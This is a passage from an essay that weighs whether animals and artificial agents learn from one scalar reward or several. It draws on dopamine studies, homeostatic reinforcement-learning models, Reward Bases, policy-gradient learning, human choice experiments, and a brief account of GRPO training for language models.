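In 11 mice, the combined activity of dopamine neurons rose after both tones, but more after the one that matched the animal's need. The peaks, in standard deviations above baseline, averaged:

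| State | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Thirsty | 4.4 | 8.4 |

This combined signal can't show whether the same neurons responded to both tones, so the experimenters also imaged individual cells. In hungry mice, 72 per cent of 84 neurons responded to both tones, as did 62 per cent of 69 neurons in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other.

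The experimenters also created hunger artificially by activating neurons in the hypothalamus that promote eating. In mice that had eaten freely, this raised the average peak response to the food tone from 2.4 to about 6 standard deviations but did not significantly change the response to the water tone. Dopamine neurons therefore seem to receive information about particular needs, even though most of them respond to cues for both food and water.

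These results fit a single signal in which hunger increases the weight on food and thirst increases the weight on water. They don't rule out some specialisation. The strength of a neuron's response to one tone explained only 25 to 30 per cent of the variation in its response to the other, and the experimenters couldn't reliably follow the same cells from hungry days to thirsty ones.

A response to a tone is also indirect evidence about reward. When a tone plays before any food or water arrives, it changes V(s′) in the error equation, while r is still zero. Overlapping responses to the two tones therefore suggest that the brain combines its predictions about food and water, but the rewards themselves could still be separate.

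Mamaligas and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that, over the longer period after an animal swallows, largely separate groups of dopamine neurons respond to food and to water. This is the strongest evidence here for something like a vector reward, because the signals come from the food and water themselves and differ between the two needs. But the two groups might still act on the same synapses and have the same effect on learning. Experimenters could test this by activating only the water group after a thirsty mouse presses a lever for food. If the mouse then pressed that lever more, the water signal would be acting as a general reward. If the mouse learned only about actions that had led to water, the case for separate rewards would be much stronger.

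## Do changing bodily needs require more than one reward?

Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have vector rewards, and their best evidence is that hunger and thirst change how much food and water are worth. But a reward can vary with the condition of the body and still be one number, so changing needs don't by themselves require several rewards. An animal with changing needs does benefit from learning about food and water separately, because it can then act on a new need without relearning where to find each one.

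### The argument from many drives

Vamplew and colleagues predict that if vector rewards suit intelligent agents better than scalar rewards do, evolution will have produced animals that have them. Animals have many innate drives, and even one nutrient can involve several signals. Salt, for example, triggers taste receptors, internal signals of ingestion and detectors that monitor the concentration of the blood. But an animal with many drives could still have only one reward, a scalar that adds up the contributions of all of them.

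They also argue that some drives can't share a reward signal because they work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. This doesn't follow, because a reward function could subtract 5 for every second of a burn and 1 for every hour of an empty stomach, and an agent that maximised the total would deal with the burn first.

Vamplew and colleagues next argue that no chemical or region in the brain acts as a global reward. Dopamine seems to signal errors in predicting reward rather than reward itself. Serotonin and oxytocin matter for pleasure and attachment, but neither could plausibly be the reward behind all goal-directed behaviour. They seem right about the chemicals, but a single quantity doesn't need its own chemical, since the brain could add several inputs together where they converge. They anticipate this objection and reply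 that any global signal would merely be "hard-coded to achieve multiple objectives". That concedes a lot, because defenders of scalar reward claim that one signal can combine several objectives.

Vamplew and colleagues' best premise is that, although the vmPFC may represent something like a common currency, the "exchange rate" between this currency and the animal's needs keeps changing. Food is worth more in this currency when the animal is hungry, and drink when it is thirsty. Salt is an example of how much such a rate can change. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats with normal sodium levels licked less when they tasted a salty solution, and their dopamine neurons fired below baseline. After sodium depletion, the rats licked vigorously and the same kind of neuron fired even more than it had for sugar.

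No fixed value for salt could produce both responses. This refutes scalar reward only if a scalar reward encodes "a single, fixed weighting of objectives", as Vamplew and colleagues state in a 2023 summary of their argument.

### Putting the body into the state

A scalar reward doesn't have to use fixed weights. Let φ(outcome) list the amounts of food and water in an outcome, and let the weights $w$ depend on the animal's state, including the condition of its body:

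$$r = w(\text{state}) \cdot \varphi(\text{outcome}) = w_{\text{food}}\,\varphi_{\text{food}} + w_{\text{water}}\,\varphi_{\text{water}}$$

Suppose a rat's reward gives food a weight of 3 and water a weight of 1 when the rat is hungry, and reverses those weights when it is thirsty. A food pellet then gives a reward of 3 when the rat is hungry and 1 when it is thirsty, but the reward is a single number in both cases. Salt could have a negative weight in a rat with plenty of sodium and a positive weight in one that is short of it.

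This is an ordinary reward function if the body counts as part of the agent's environment, as it usually does in reinforcement learning. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* treats the body this way and has the agent maximise a single sum of rewards. The shifting rates in the vmPFC are therefore evidence against fixed weights, but not against scalar reward.

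The reply makes the problem much larger, according to *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind the Reward Bases model. A room with 36 squares has 36 states, but if the agent must also distinguish ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst, there are 3,600. To keep the hypothesis from becoming trivial, researchers also have to measure need separately from choice, for example by the number of hours since the animal last ate.

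### One number from many needs

The weights of 3 and 1 are arbitrary, but a theory of the body could supply them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that reward is whatever brings the body closer to its targets. They describe the body by a list of variables $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$, such as glucose level and temperature, each with a target $h_i^*$. The "drive" is the distance from these targets:

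$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

If an outcome changes the variables by $K$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

When $n$ and $m$ are both 2, the drive is straight-line distance. Suppose a rat is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water. Its drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. A meal that eliminates the food shortage reduces the drive to 3, for a reward of 2. A drink that eliminates the water shortage reduces it to 4, for a reward of 1. If the two shortages swap, so do the rewards, which reverses the exchange rate between food and water even though the formula is the same. Eating past the target would increase the drive, so the reward would be negative.

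A shortage of one thing also reduces the reward for relieving a shortage of another. If this rat had no water shortage, the same meal would take its drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4 instead of 2. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect with findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus. When $n > m > 1$, the model also predicts that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and that the animal avoids risk because one severe shortage is worse than several mild ones.

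Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its targets, provided that it discounts the future. The reason is easiest to see by adding up the rewards step by step. Each drive level appears twice in the sum, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1}).$$

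The agent can't change its starting drive, $D(H_0)$, so it can get more reward only by reducing its later drives. With γ = 0.9, the rat gets 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 if it eats before drinking and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 if it drinks first. Eating first is better because it leaves the rat with a drive of 3 between the two steps instead of 4. Without discounting, both orders give 5, and the agent has no reason to make up a shortage sooner. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount.

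The same reward can make an agent prepare for a need it doesn't have yet. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but when experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue before each daily injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned a similar response, because warming up at the cue later kept its temperature closer to the target.

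Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe versions of the model that use deep neural networks to learn from images and one that has worked in real robots. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to dopamine responses to salt. None of this shows that brains compute the distance in the formula. The formula also needs its own exchange rate to set how large a glucose shortage counts as much as one degree of fever. Keramati and Gutkin leave evolution to set such parameters. But the model shows that one number can account for many changing needs.

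### One value for each kind of reward

An agent with this reward can still be slow to adapt. In the basic version, it learns a value for each combination of outside situation and bodily condition, so it has to experience thirst before it can learn what a water spout is worth to a thirsty animal. In *Reward Bases*, Beren Millidge and colleagues proposed a way round this. Their agent keeps each kind of reward separate and learns a value for it, $V_i$, from its own prediction error. When it has to choose, it combines the stored values using its present needs as weights:

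$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i V_i(s)$$

If the weights never changed, this would give the same total as ordinary learning from a single reward, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The difference appears only when the weights change. Suppose a rat has learned that a left turn leads to one pellet and a right turn to one drink:

| Turn | Stored food value | Stored water value | Total when hungry (weights 3 and 1) | Total when thirsty (weights 1 and 3) |
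|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

This rat turns right as soon as it gets thirsty. A rat that stored only the totals from when it was hungry, 3 for left and 1 for right, would keep turning left. Each pellet now gives it a reward of 1, so if it corrects a tenth of the error each time, the value of left falls from 3 to 2.8 after one trip and 2.62 after the next. If it alternated between the two sides, it would need seven trips to each before right had the higher value. If it always took the turn with the higher value, it would never switch, because the value of left would fall toward 1 but stay above the 1 stored for right.

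A rat that stored a separate total for each bodily condition would also turn right at once if it had been thirsty in this maze before. To distinguish it from a Reward Bases rat, experimenters have to give the animal a need it has never had before. Robinson and Berridge did this in 2013 with rats that had learned to associate one lever with sugar and another with very unpleasant salt water. They gave the rats drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a condition the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever.

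*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments with a similar result. Rats that had tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour later sought out the bitter or sour taste on its own when they were short of sodium, even if they had never tasted salt while short of it. A study cited by Millidge and colleagues provides some evidence from dopamine as well. After rats ate or drank their fill of one of two rewards, the lever for that reward caused a smaller dopamine response on the first trial, before the rats had received the reward from it again.

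These findings rule out an animal that stores only one total for each lever, and they are hard to explain with one total for each bodily condition. They don't rule out a scalar reward, because a rat could remember that a lever brings salt and then work out what salt is worth to it now. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model in which the agent learns what each action brings, then calculates from its present needs how much that outcome would reduce its drive. Such an agent could approach the salt lever on the first trial while maximising a single reward.

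*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that planning of this kind is unlikely to be the general explanation, because insects also adjust their behaviour to their needs and have no cortex to plan with. This argument is reasonable for everyday hunger and thirst but weaker for the salt experiment, since rats do have a cortex and an insect's response to familiar hunger doesn't show that it could do what the rats did.

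### What the separate values leave out

Each stored value $V_i$ is a forecast of how much of one reward the animal will get if it keeps behaving as it did while learning. When its needs change, its behaviour should change too, and the forecast may then be wrong. Suppose the left turn leads to a second junction, with a pellet on one side and a tank worth five drinks on the other. The hungry rat has always taken the pellet, so its stored water value for turning left is 0. When it gets thirsty, it calculates 1 for left and 3 for right, so it turns right for one drink, even though turning left and then going to the tank would have been worth 15.

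Millidge and colleagues simulated a related problem in a room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. Each time the valuable object changed, the Reward Bases agent adapted much faster than an ordinary learner but still needed some retraining. They attribute this to imprecise value estimates, though estimates learned while the agent followed its old routes could have the same effect. An older method called the successor representation did about equally well. It stores estimates of how often the agent will visit each square from every other square, then multiplies them by the current rewards. This method required 1,296 stored numbers, compared with 108 for Reward Bases.

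The model also applies current weights to all future rewards. If a rat isn't thirsty now but will be by evening, the model gives the evening's water a low weight, even if the rat gets thirsty every evening. Keramati and Gutkin's agent can handle such predictable needs by learning to drink in advance, though it lacks this model's ability to handle needs that the animal has never had. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain might set the weights in a more sophisticated way, which could help with predictable needs.

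Animals also seem to learn less about rewards they don't currently need. In one study, experimenters trained some animals to expect food after a cue while they were full. Their dopamine neurons later responded to the food and not to the cue, as if the animals had not learned that the cue predicted food. To explain this, Millidge and colleagues added a version in which each need scales its own prediction error. But this makes instant adaptation less reliable. If the weight on water is zero while the rat explores, the rat learns nothing about where the water is and has no stored value to use when it gets thirsty.

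### Juice and banana

If the brain has separate errors for food and drink, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one than to the other. Millidge and colleagues looked for such neurons in Lak, Stauffer and Schultz's recordings from a monkey that chose between juice and banana mash. They analysed the responses of 19 neurons to five pictures, three of which stood for different amounts of juice and two for different amounts of banana.

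All 19 neurons fired more for rewards that the monkey valued more. But in seven of them, the strength of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. Millidge and colleagues shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times and never found as many as seven such neurons. One neuron fired below baseline after the picture for the larger portion of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. If every neuron carried the same error, those that responded strongly to the most juice should also have responded strongly to the most banana, but the group as a whole did not show this pattern.

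Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors, which is a problem for the simplest version of the model, in which each neuron handles one kind of reward. The general idea could still hold, because in a simulated network, ten dopamine neurons with random mixtures of the errors were enough to learn the correct values of juice and banana.

This is weak evidence for separate errors and even weaker evidence for separate rewards. The neurons could differ even if the animal learned from one scalar reward, as in the model of the mice that counted towers. They were also responding to pictures, not to the juice and banana themselves.

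### One learner or four

Separate values could be useful even to an agent whose needs change predictably. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared a single learner with a team of four in a simulated grid. Each corner of the grid was rich in a different resource. The agent saw only the squares around it and its own four internal levels, which fell a little at every step. It had 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four at 5.

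The single learner got Keramati and Gutkin's reward for all four needs together. Each learner in the team got a reward for only one need. To choose a move, the team added the four learners' values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. The single learner and the team as a whole each had roughly 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single learner reliably reached every target the researchers tried, but it needed a long initial period of random moves to do the task well. The team did as well as the best single learners, or better, with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because the needs take turns controlling the agent. When the food learner leads the agent to food, the water learner learns about places it would not have visited otherwise.

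The team was also more robust. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The single learner's other three levels went off target and did not clearly recover, while the team kept its levels steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to various environments. The team again explored without being told to and coped better with change, and it kept working well as the number of needs increased.

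The two agents in the 2022 experiment differed in their rewards as well as in the number of learners. The researchers set $n$ to 4 and $m$ to 2, so the team's separate rewards don't add up to the single learner's reward. If a food shortage falls from 2 to 1 while a water shortage stays at 3, the food learner gets 4 − 1 = 3, whatever the water shortage is. The single learner gets √97 − √82, or about 0.8. Some of the team's advantage could come from this difference. A single learner trained on the sum of the four separate rewards would have been a better comparison.

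Even if the whole advantage comes from having separate learners, they make an agent learn faster and more robustly without changing which goals it can have. Dulberg and colleagues scored each agent with a single number, its total distance from the four targets. The team of learners also added its values on one scale before every move, so it had both several rewards and a common currency. Vamplew and colleagues themselves cite research in which splitting one reward into several related ones helped an agent learn. An engineer with a single overall goal could split the reward for purely practical reasons.

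Their argument about flexibility is similar. An agent that receives a vector reward can learn what it would need for other goals while pursuing its present one, so it can switch goals quickly. This is a good reason to track food and water separately during learning, but it doesn't show that several rewards are necessary.

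## Would choosing without stored values count against scalar reward?

Most of the simulated animals that coped with hunger and thirst chose by comparing stored values. Hayden and Niv propose that brains often skip this step and learn directly what to do. If they are right, many choices involve no common currency, but an animal could still have learned to make them from a single reward, as several standard reinforcement-learning methods do.

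Hayden and Niv begin their argument with the effort it takes to value things. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to work out what either is worth. They can take the orange if they are thirsty and the car if they have a long journey to make. Exact values help mainly when two options are close, and even then a person can pick at random, repeat an old choice or follow a rule of thumb. Hayden and Niv also mention shoppers who spend so long choosing between brands of tuna that the time is worth more than the money they save. This would be odd if the brain routinely put time and money on one scale, though people could also have such a scale and use it badly.

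### Learning a policy directly

Suppose a rat can turn left for a pellet worth 3 or right for a crumb worth 1. A value-based learner stores an estimate for each turn, and these estimates approach 3 and 1. A policy learner instead stores two weights, $\theta_L$ and $\theta_R$, whose only job is to set the probability of each turn:

$$\pi(L) = \frac{e^{\theta_L}}{e^{\theta_L} + e^{\theta_R}}$$

If both weights start at 0, the rat turns left half the time.

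Hayden and Niv's main example is the actor-critic method. The actor holds the weights, and the critic predicts the reward in a given situation, averaged over the actions the actor tends to take. The prediction is 2 when the rat turns left and right equally often. If the rat then turns left and gets the pellet, the prediction error is 3 − 2 = 1. The reward was higher than predicted, so the actor should make a left turn more likely.

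The size of the change depends on the gradient of log π(L), which measures how sensitive the probability of the chosen action is to each weight. At even odds, it is 0.5 for the left weight and −0.5 for the right one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

$$\theta_L = 0 + 0.1 \times (3-2) \times 0.5 = 0.05, \qquad \theta_R = 0 - 0.1 \times (3-2) \times 0.5 = -0.05,$$

which raises the probability of turning left from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the critic learns at the same rate, its prediction rises from 2 to 2.1. A right turn would have given an error of −1 and moved both weights by the same amounts in the same directions. After many trips the rat nearly always turns left and the critic predicts nearly 3, but the rat has stored nothing to show that a pellet is worth three crumbs.

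A plain policy gradient doesn't need the critic. In the oldest version, called REINFORCE, the reward replaces the prediction error, so the first pellet would raise the probability of turning left to about 0.574. A crumb would also make the rat more likely to repeat the turn that led to it, but by less, so the rat tends to end up favoring the pellet. The critic's prediction is a baseline that makes learning less erratic without changing its average direction. At even odds, subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the left weight's update after a left turn and raises it equally after a right turn, so the two changes cancel out.

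Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, give the general rule behind these methods:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$. REINFORCE estimates $Q$ with the return the agent received after the action. It needs the whole return, not just the next reward. When the rat in the corridor heads for the feeder first, it gets no reward for its first step, but the return from that step is about 3.49. Learning from immediate rewards alone would not reinforce that step. Many laboratory tasks don't show this difference because the reward follows each choice immediately.

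Fox and Loewenstein therefore argue that policy-gradient methods are not free of value. The agent doesn't use values when it acts, but it needs an estimate of them to learn, even if it discards the estimate after each trip. They are right about learning, but the common-currency hypothesis is usually about values that an animal compares when it chooses, and REINFORCE has none of those. The actor-critic stores a value, but it is for being in the maze, not for either turn.

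### Weights that no longer show value

Hayden and Niv use a choice between four actions to show how much information a policy can lose. The actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor-critic may learn to always choose the third action, or always the fourth, since both policies are optimal. By chance, the agent can choose one of these two actions more often early on, which reinforces that action and makes the agent choose it even more.

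| Action | Juice | Possible weight during learning | Possible weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 drop | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 drops | 0.1 | 0 |
| Third | 3 drops | 0.95 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 drops | 0.2 | 0 |

A researcher who read the final weights as values would conclude that the fourth action was worth as little as the first. The critic can't show how the actions differ in value, because it has only one number for the whole situation. Yet the agent needed the amounts of juice, on a single scale, to learn those weights.

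During learning, the weights can correlate with value without encoding it. Here they happen to rank the actions correctly except for the tie, so a neuron that tracked them would look like a value neuron in many experiments. This is another possible explanation for the value-like activity in the OFC.

### Learning from the option not chosen

Experiments can help distinguish the two kinds of learner by showing people the result of the option they didn't choose. In a 2011 study by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, which Hayden and Niv describe, people chose between two options with different chances of reward and then saw the results of both. If both options paid out, a learner that tracks separate values should raise both values. A policy learner stores only how strongly it prefers one option over the other, so two equal results should leave that preference unchanged. If only the unchosen option paid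 out, the policy learner's preference would shift towards that option.

Li and Daw found that people's choices, and signals in their basal ganglia (which include the striatum) that resembled prediction errors, suggested opposite updates of this kind. This is evidence against two independent running averages, but weaker evidence for policy learning, because a person who stored the difference in value between the options would show the same pattern.

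In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) found a stranger result. Their 28 participants learned about pairs of symbols while in a scanner. In some pairs, one symbol won €0.50 on 75 per cent of trials and the other on 25 per cent. In others, the symbols lost €0.50 with the same probabilities. For half the pairs, participants saw the results of both symbols. After four sessions, they were shown all possible pairings of the last eight symbols, without feedback, and had to pick the more valuable symbol each time.

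For the pairs with full feedback, the results were:

| Symbol | Average result | Chosen during learning | Chosen in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 cents | 83% | 83% |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 cents | 17% | 40% |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 cents | 86% | 61% |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 cents | 14% | 17% |

Across all pairings in the final test, not only those between the two symbols, people chose a symbol that lost money on average more often than they chose one that made money. Hayden and Niv see this as a sign of policy learning. The losing symbol had been the right choice in its old pair and the winning symbol had been the wrong one, so people seem to have carried over their earlier preference instead of the symbols' values.

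Palminteri and colleagues conclude instead from the same data that participants must have retained some information about how good the symbols were. During learning, people chose the best winning symbol and the better losing symbol about equally often, at 83 and 86 per cent. If the final test had only reflected those habits, people should have chosen the two equally often again, but they chose them 83 and 61 per cent of the time. There was also no reversal for pairs with partial feedback, where people chose the less rewarding symbol 51 per cent of the time and the less punishing one 45 per cent.

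### Relative values as a rival explanation

Palminteri and colleagues propose that people do learn values, but measure each result against the average for its pair. The losing pair averages −25 cents, so a symbol that loses 12.5 cents on average is 12.5 cents above its pair's average. The winning pair averages +25 cents, so a symbol that wins 12.5 cents on average is 12.5 cents below. In the model that best fitted the participants, this adjustment was only partial, and the two symbols ended up at about +5 and −5 cents. Because the learned values still partly reflected the actual amounts, the model also reproduced people's preference for the best winning symbol over the better losing one.

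This kind of learning would explain why people learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win money. Once someone has learned to avoid a loss, they usually neither win nor lose anything, which gives an ordinary value learner little to reinforce. But if outcomes are measured against the expected loss, avoiding it counts as a success.

Values can also adapt to the range of the amounts at stake. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn about pairs of symbols that involved either 10 cents or €1. In a later test, participants chose a symbol with a 75 per cent chance of 10 cents 71 per cent of the time, but one with a 25 per cent chance of €1 only 41 per cent of the time, even though the €1 symbol was worth more on average (25 cents, compared with 7.5 cents). This preference makes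 sense if the brain counts the larger prize in each pair as 1, whether it is 10 cents or €1, because the averages then become 0.75 for the 10-cent symbol and 0.25 for the €1 symbol.

A mixture of absolute and adapted values fitted these choices better than the other models, including one that Bavard and colleagues call "POLICY". But that model learns ordinary values and rescales them at the time of choice, so its poorer fit doesn't test Hayden and Niv's proposal. A policy learner might also have preferred the 10-cent symbol, which had been the right choice in its own pair.

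Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) tested this more closely in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*. People learned about options in pairs. In one pair, the better option paid 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In another pair, the better option also paid 80 per cent of the time, but the other paid 60 per cent. Klein and colleagues then offered the two 80 per cent options together. If people had learned absolute values, they would have been indifferent, but on the first such choice they preferred the option whose partner had paid less often. In a further experiment, people even preferred an option that paid 60 per cent of the time to one that paid 80 per cent, after learning about the first alongside a 10 per cent option and the second alongside a 70 per cent option.

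Klein and colleagues are too quick to call their data incompatible with policy learning. They argue that a new pair should require a new policy, so the first choice should be random. But if the weights belong to individual options and carry over to new pairs, a policy gradient also favours the option with the worse partner. When both options in a pair are equally likely to be chosen, the better option's expected weight grows in proportion to the gap between the two, so it initially grows three times as fast for a gap of 60 points as for one of 20.

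Klein and colleagues' other tests are more informative. An actor-critic model fitted people's first choices in new pairs poorly, and people did not reliably prefer options they had chosen more often before. But Palminteri and colleagues' model of relative values also fitted those first choices poorly. Klein and colleagues needed a simpler version, which stores only the difference between the two options in a pair. This is similar to a policy, except that the stored number settles at the difference in reward instead of growing until the agent always makes the same choice.

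The brain data don't distinguish between the theories either. In Klein's participants, activity in the striatum rose with the result of the chosen option and fell with the result of the unchosen one. Hayden and Niv read a similar pattern in Li and Daw's study as a sign of policy learning, while Klein and colleagues read it as an error in predicting relative value. The human evidence so far probably favors relative values by a modest margin, but relative values give little support to a fixed common currency.

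### Does the brain learn policies at all?

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argue more broadly in *Value-free reinforcement learning* that policy-gradient models explain a range of behavioural and neural findings more simply than value-based models do, because they optimise behaviour without first learning what each action is worth. Fox and Loewenstein reply that simplicity depends on whether one counts parameters or memory. A policy-gradient model may need fewer parameters to fit someone's choices, but a learner using REINFORCE has to remember the steps of each episode until it knows the return, whereas a value-based learner can update at every step without storing the earlier ones.

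Some direct support comes from mice. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* found that direct policy learning explained better than value learning how mice learned that a cue predicted reward. In its model, dopamine sets how fast the policy changes. In the usual actor-critic account, dopamine instead carries a prediction error that can be positive or negative, and the critic is in the lower part of the striatum, where the mouse study places part of the actor.

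An imaging study of 39 people, *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, found both signals that fit an actor-critic and signals for updating the values of individual actions. The brain may well learn in both ways, in which case the share of choices that depend on stored values could vary with the task.

### The reward stays the same

If further research showed that people and animals almost never compare stored values, this would be a serious problem for the common-currency hypothesis in its usual form. It would not count against scalar reward, because $J$ in the policy-gradient rule is the same expected sum of rewards that a value-based learner maximises. The two kinds of method differ in what the agent stores while learning, but Fox and Loewenstein point out that they generally arrive at the same optimal policy.

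Defenders of scalar reward have no reason to insist on stored values. Silver and colleagues say their paper addresses the problem an agent has to solve, not the nature of the agent, and they accept that the best way to maximise reward may be an undiscovered algorithm. An agent that optimised its policy directly would satisfy their hypothesis just as well as one that stored a value for every action.

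Learning a policy doesn't remove the need for an exchange rate either. If a rat had separate returns for food and water, each would produce its own update to the policy. Multiplying the food update by 3 and the water update by 2, then adding them, gives exactly the same result as combining the rewards in those proportions first. The trade-off between food and water is then made in the learning rule instead of at the moment of choice, so in the terms of the opening section, the rat has a learning-phase currency but no decision-phase one.

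Developers of language models already use this kind of training on a large scale. A common older method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward and serve as the critic. Group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops that network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program or another model scores each one, and the average score of the group becomes the baseline:

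$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of four answers to a maths problem are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The right answers get an advantage $A$ of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training then makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. If all four answers are right, the model learns nothing from this comparison.

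The method stores no values but depends entirely on a scalar reward. The algorithm calculates the group average, which is a rough estimate of the question's value, and then discards it, much as Fox and Loewenstein describe. Dividing by the standard deviation resembles the adaptation that Bavard and colleagues found in people. If right answers scored 10 instead of 1, the advantages would be the same, so a designer couldn't make some questions count for more just by raising their rewards. Strictly speaking, the method therefore doesn't maximise the total reward across all questions.

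Policy methods can also apply where ordinary value functions don't exist. Those functions require assumptions, such as risk neutrality and a particular form of discounting, that animals may not satisfy. Fox and Loewenstein note that a policy gradient can still work if the agent can judge how successful a whole history was, even if that judgement can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for single steps. Evidence that brains learn policies is therefore compatible with animals having goals that don't fit scalar reward, but it doesn't show that they have such goals.

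### Learning without reward

Designs that learn without any reward are more likely to challenge scalar reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed one in 2019, in a theory that habits form through repetition alone. Each time an animal performs an action, the strength of that habit moves towards 1 and those of the alternatives towards 0. With a step size of 0.1, each press of a lever closes a tenth of the gap to 1, so a pressing habit would go from 0.5 to 0.55 after one press and 0.595 after the next, whether or not food arrived.

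If most behaviour consisted of such habits, reward would explain less of what animals do. But repetition alone can't select useful actions, because it would reinforce whatever the animal happened to do first. In the theory of Miller and colleagues, a separate goal-directed process learns about rewards, competes with the habits, and produces many of the actions that become habits through repetition. A rat that now presses a lever out of habit began pressing it because that brought food. Such habits are therefore a limited challenge to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and they don't count against the claim that a scalar can express the rat's goal.

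A more ambitious proposal drops reward altogether. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, describe agents that act to minimise surprise, so that their exchanges with the world stay predictable. The optimal policy corresponds to prior expectations about how the world will unfold. Such an agent keeps warm because it expects to be warm and acts to make that true. But something still has to determine that the agent expects warmth and not cold, and those expectations largely fill the role of a reward function.

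Choice heuristics bear more directly on the reward hypothesis, because they can produce preferences that no scalar reward fits. Hayden and Niv discuss the "priority heuristic", in which people compare options on one feature and move to the next only if the options are too close on the first. For gambles over gains, the usual order is the smallest possible gain, then its probability, then the largest possible gain. In Allais's first problem, the smallest gains are $1 million and nothing, a large enough difference that someone using the heuristic takes the sure million. In the second, both are nothing, and the chances of getting nothing, 90 and 89 per cent, are too close to matter, so the person chooses the gamble with the largest prize, $5 million. Together, these choices violate independence, and the heuristic produces them without computing a value for any gamble.

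If such rules explained most choices, that would undermine the idea that people maximise a fixed utility. As with Allais's problem, it would refute the reward hypothesis only if people kept the resulting preferences on reflection. Someone may use a quick rule because working out the best answer isn't worth the effort, and they could have learned that rule from a scalar reward.

Imitation seems to deserve the most attention from anyone who thinks reward explains intelligence. A learner that copies a demonstrator follows the gradient of log π for each of the demonstrator's actions, as in the policy-gradient rule, but doesn't multiply it by a reward. Language models acquire most of their command of language this way, by learning to predict the next word of human-written text, before anyone trains them on a reward.

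Silver and colleagues intend their hypothesis to be much stronger than the claim that some reward can encode any behaviour, so calling every correct prediction a reward of 1 would not be enough to support it. If people and animals acquired most of their abilities by copying, whether or not copying was rewarded, reward might still be enough to produce intelligence, but most of their intelligence would not have come from it.

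## What can a fact about brains show about how to build agents?

Even a complete account of value in the brain wouldn't tell us how to reward a machine. We would also need to know where the brain's scale of value comes from, why evolution produced it, and whether artificial agents have to solve the same problems as animals.

### The missing premises

Written out in full, the argument from a common currency to scalar reward goes like this:

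1. The brain compares options on one scale of value.
2. That scale is what the animal maximises, or the animal acquired it by maximising a single reward.
3. Evolution arrived at this design because it works well or because it is hard to avoid.
4. Artificial agents face much the same problem as animals.
5. Therefore, designers should give artificial agents a scalar reward.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument for vector reward has the same structure as the argument for scalar reward. It starts from many drives and neural signals instead of one scale, and assumes that these are separate rewards rather than parts of one. It then relies on the same claims about evolution and artificial agents. Anyone who rejects those claims when they are used to support a single reward can't use them to argue for several.

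The evidence that the brain uses a common scale is moderately good within a single task and poor across tasks. But even a perfectly stable scale could have come from several rewards, because what an agent learns from and how it chooses can vary independently:

| | Compares options on one scale | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from one reward | An agent that stores a value for each action | A policy-gradient agent |
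| Learns from several rewards | A Reward Bases agent, which adds its food and water values when it chooses | An agent that always takes the safest action and considers food only to break ties |

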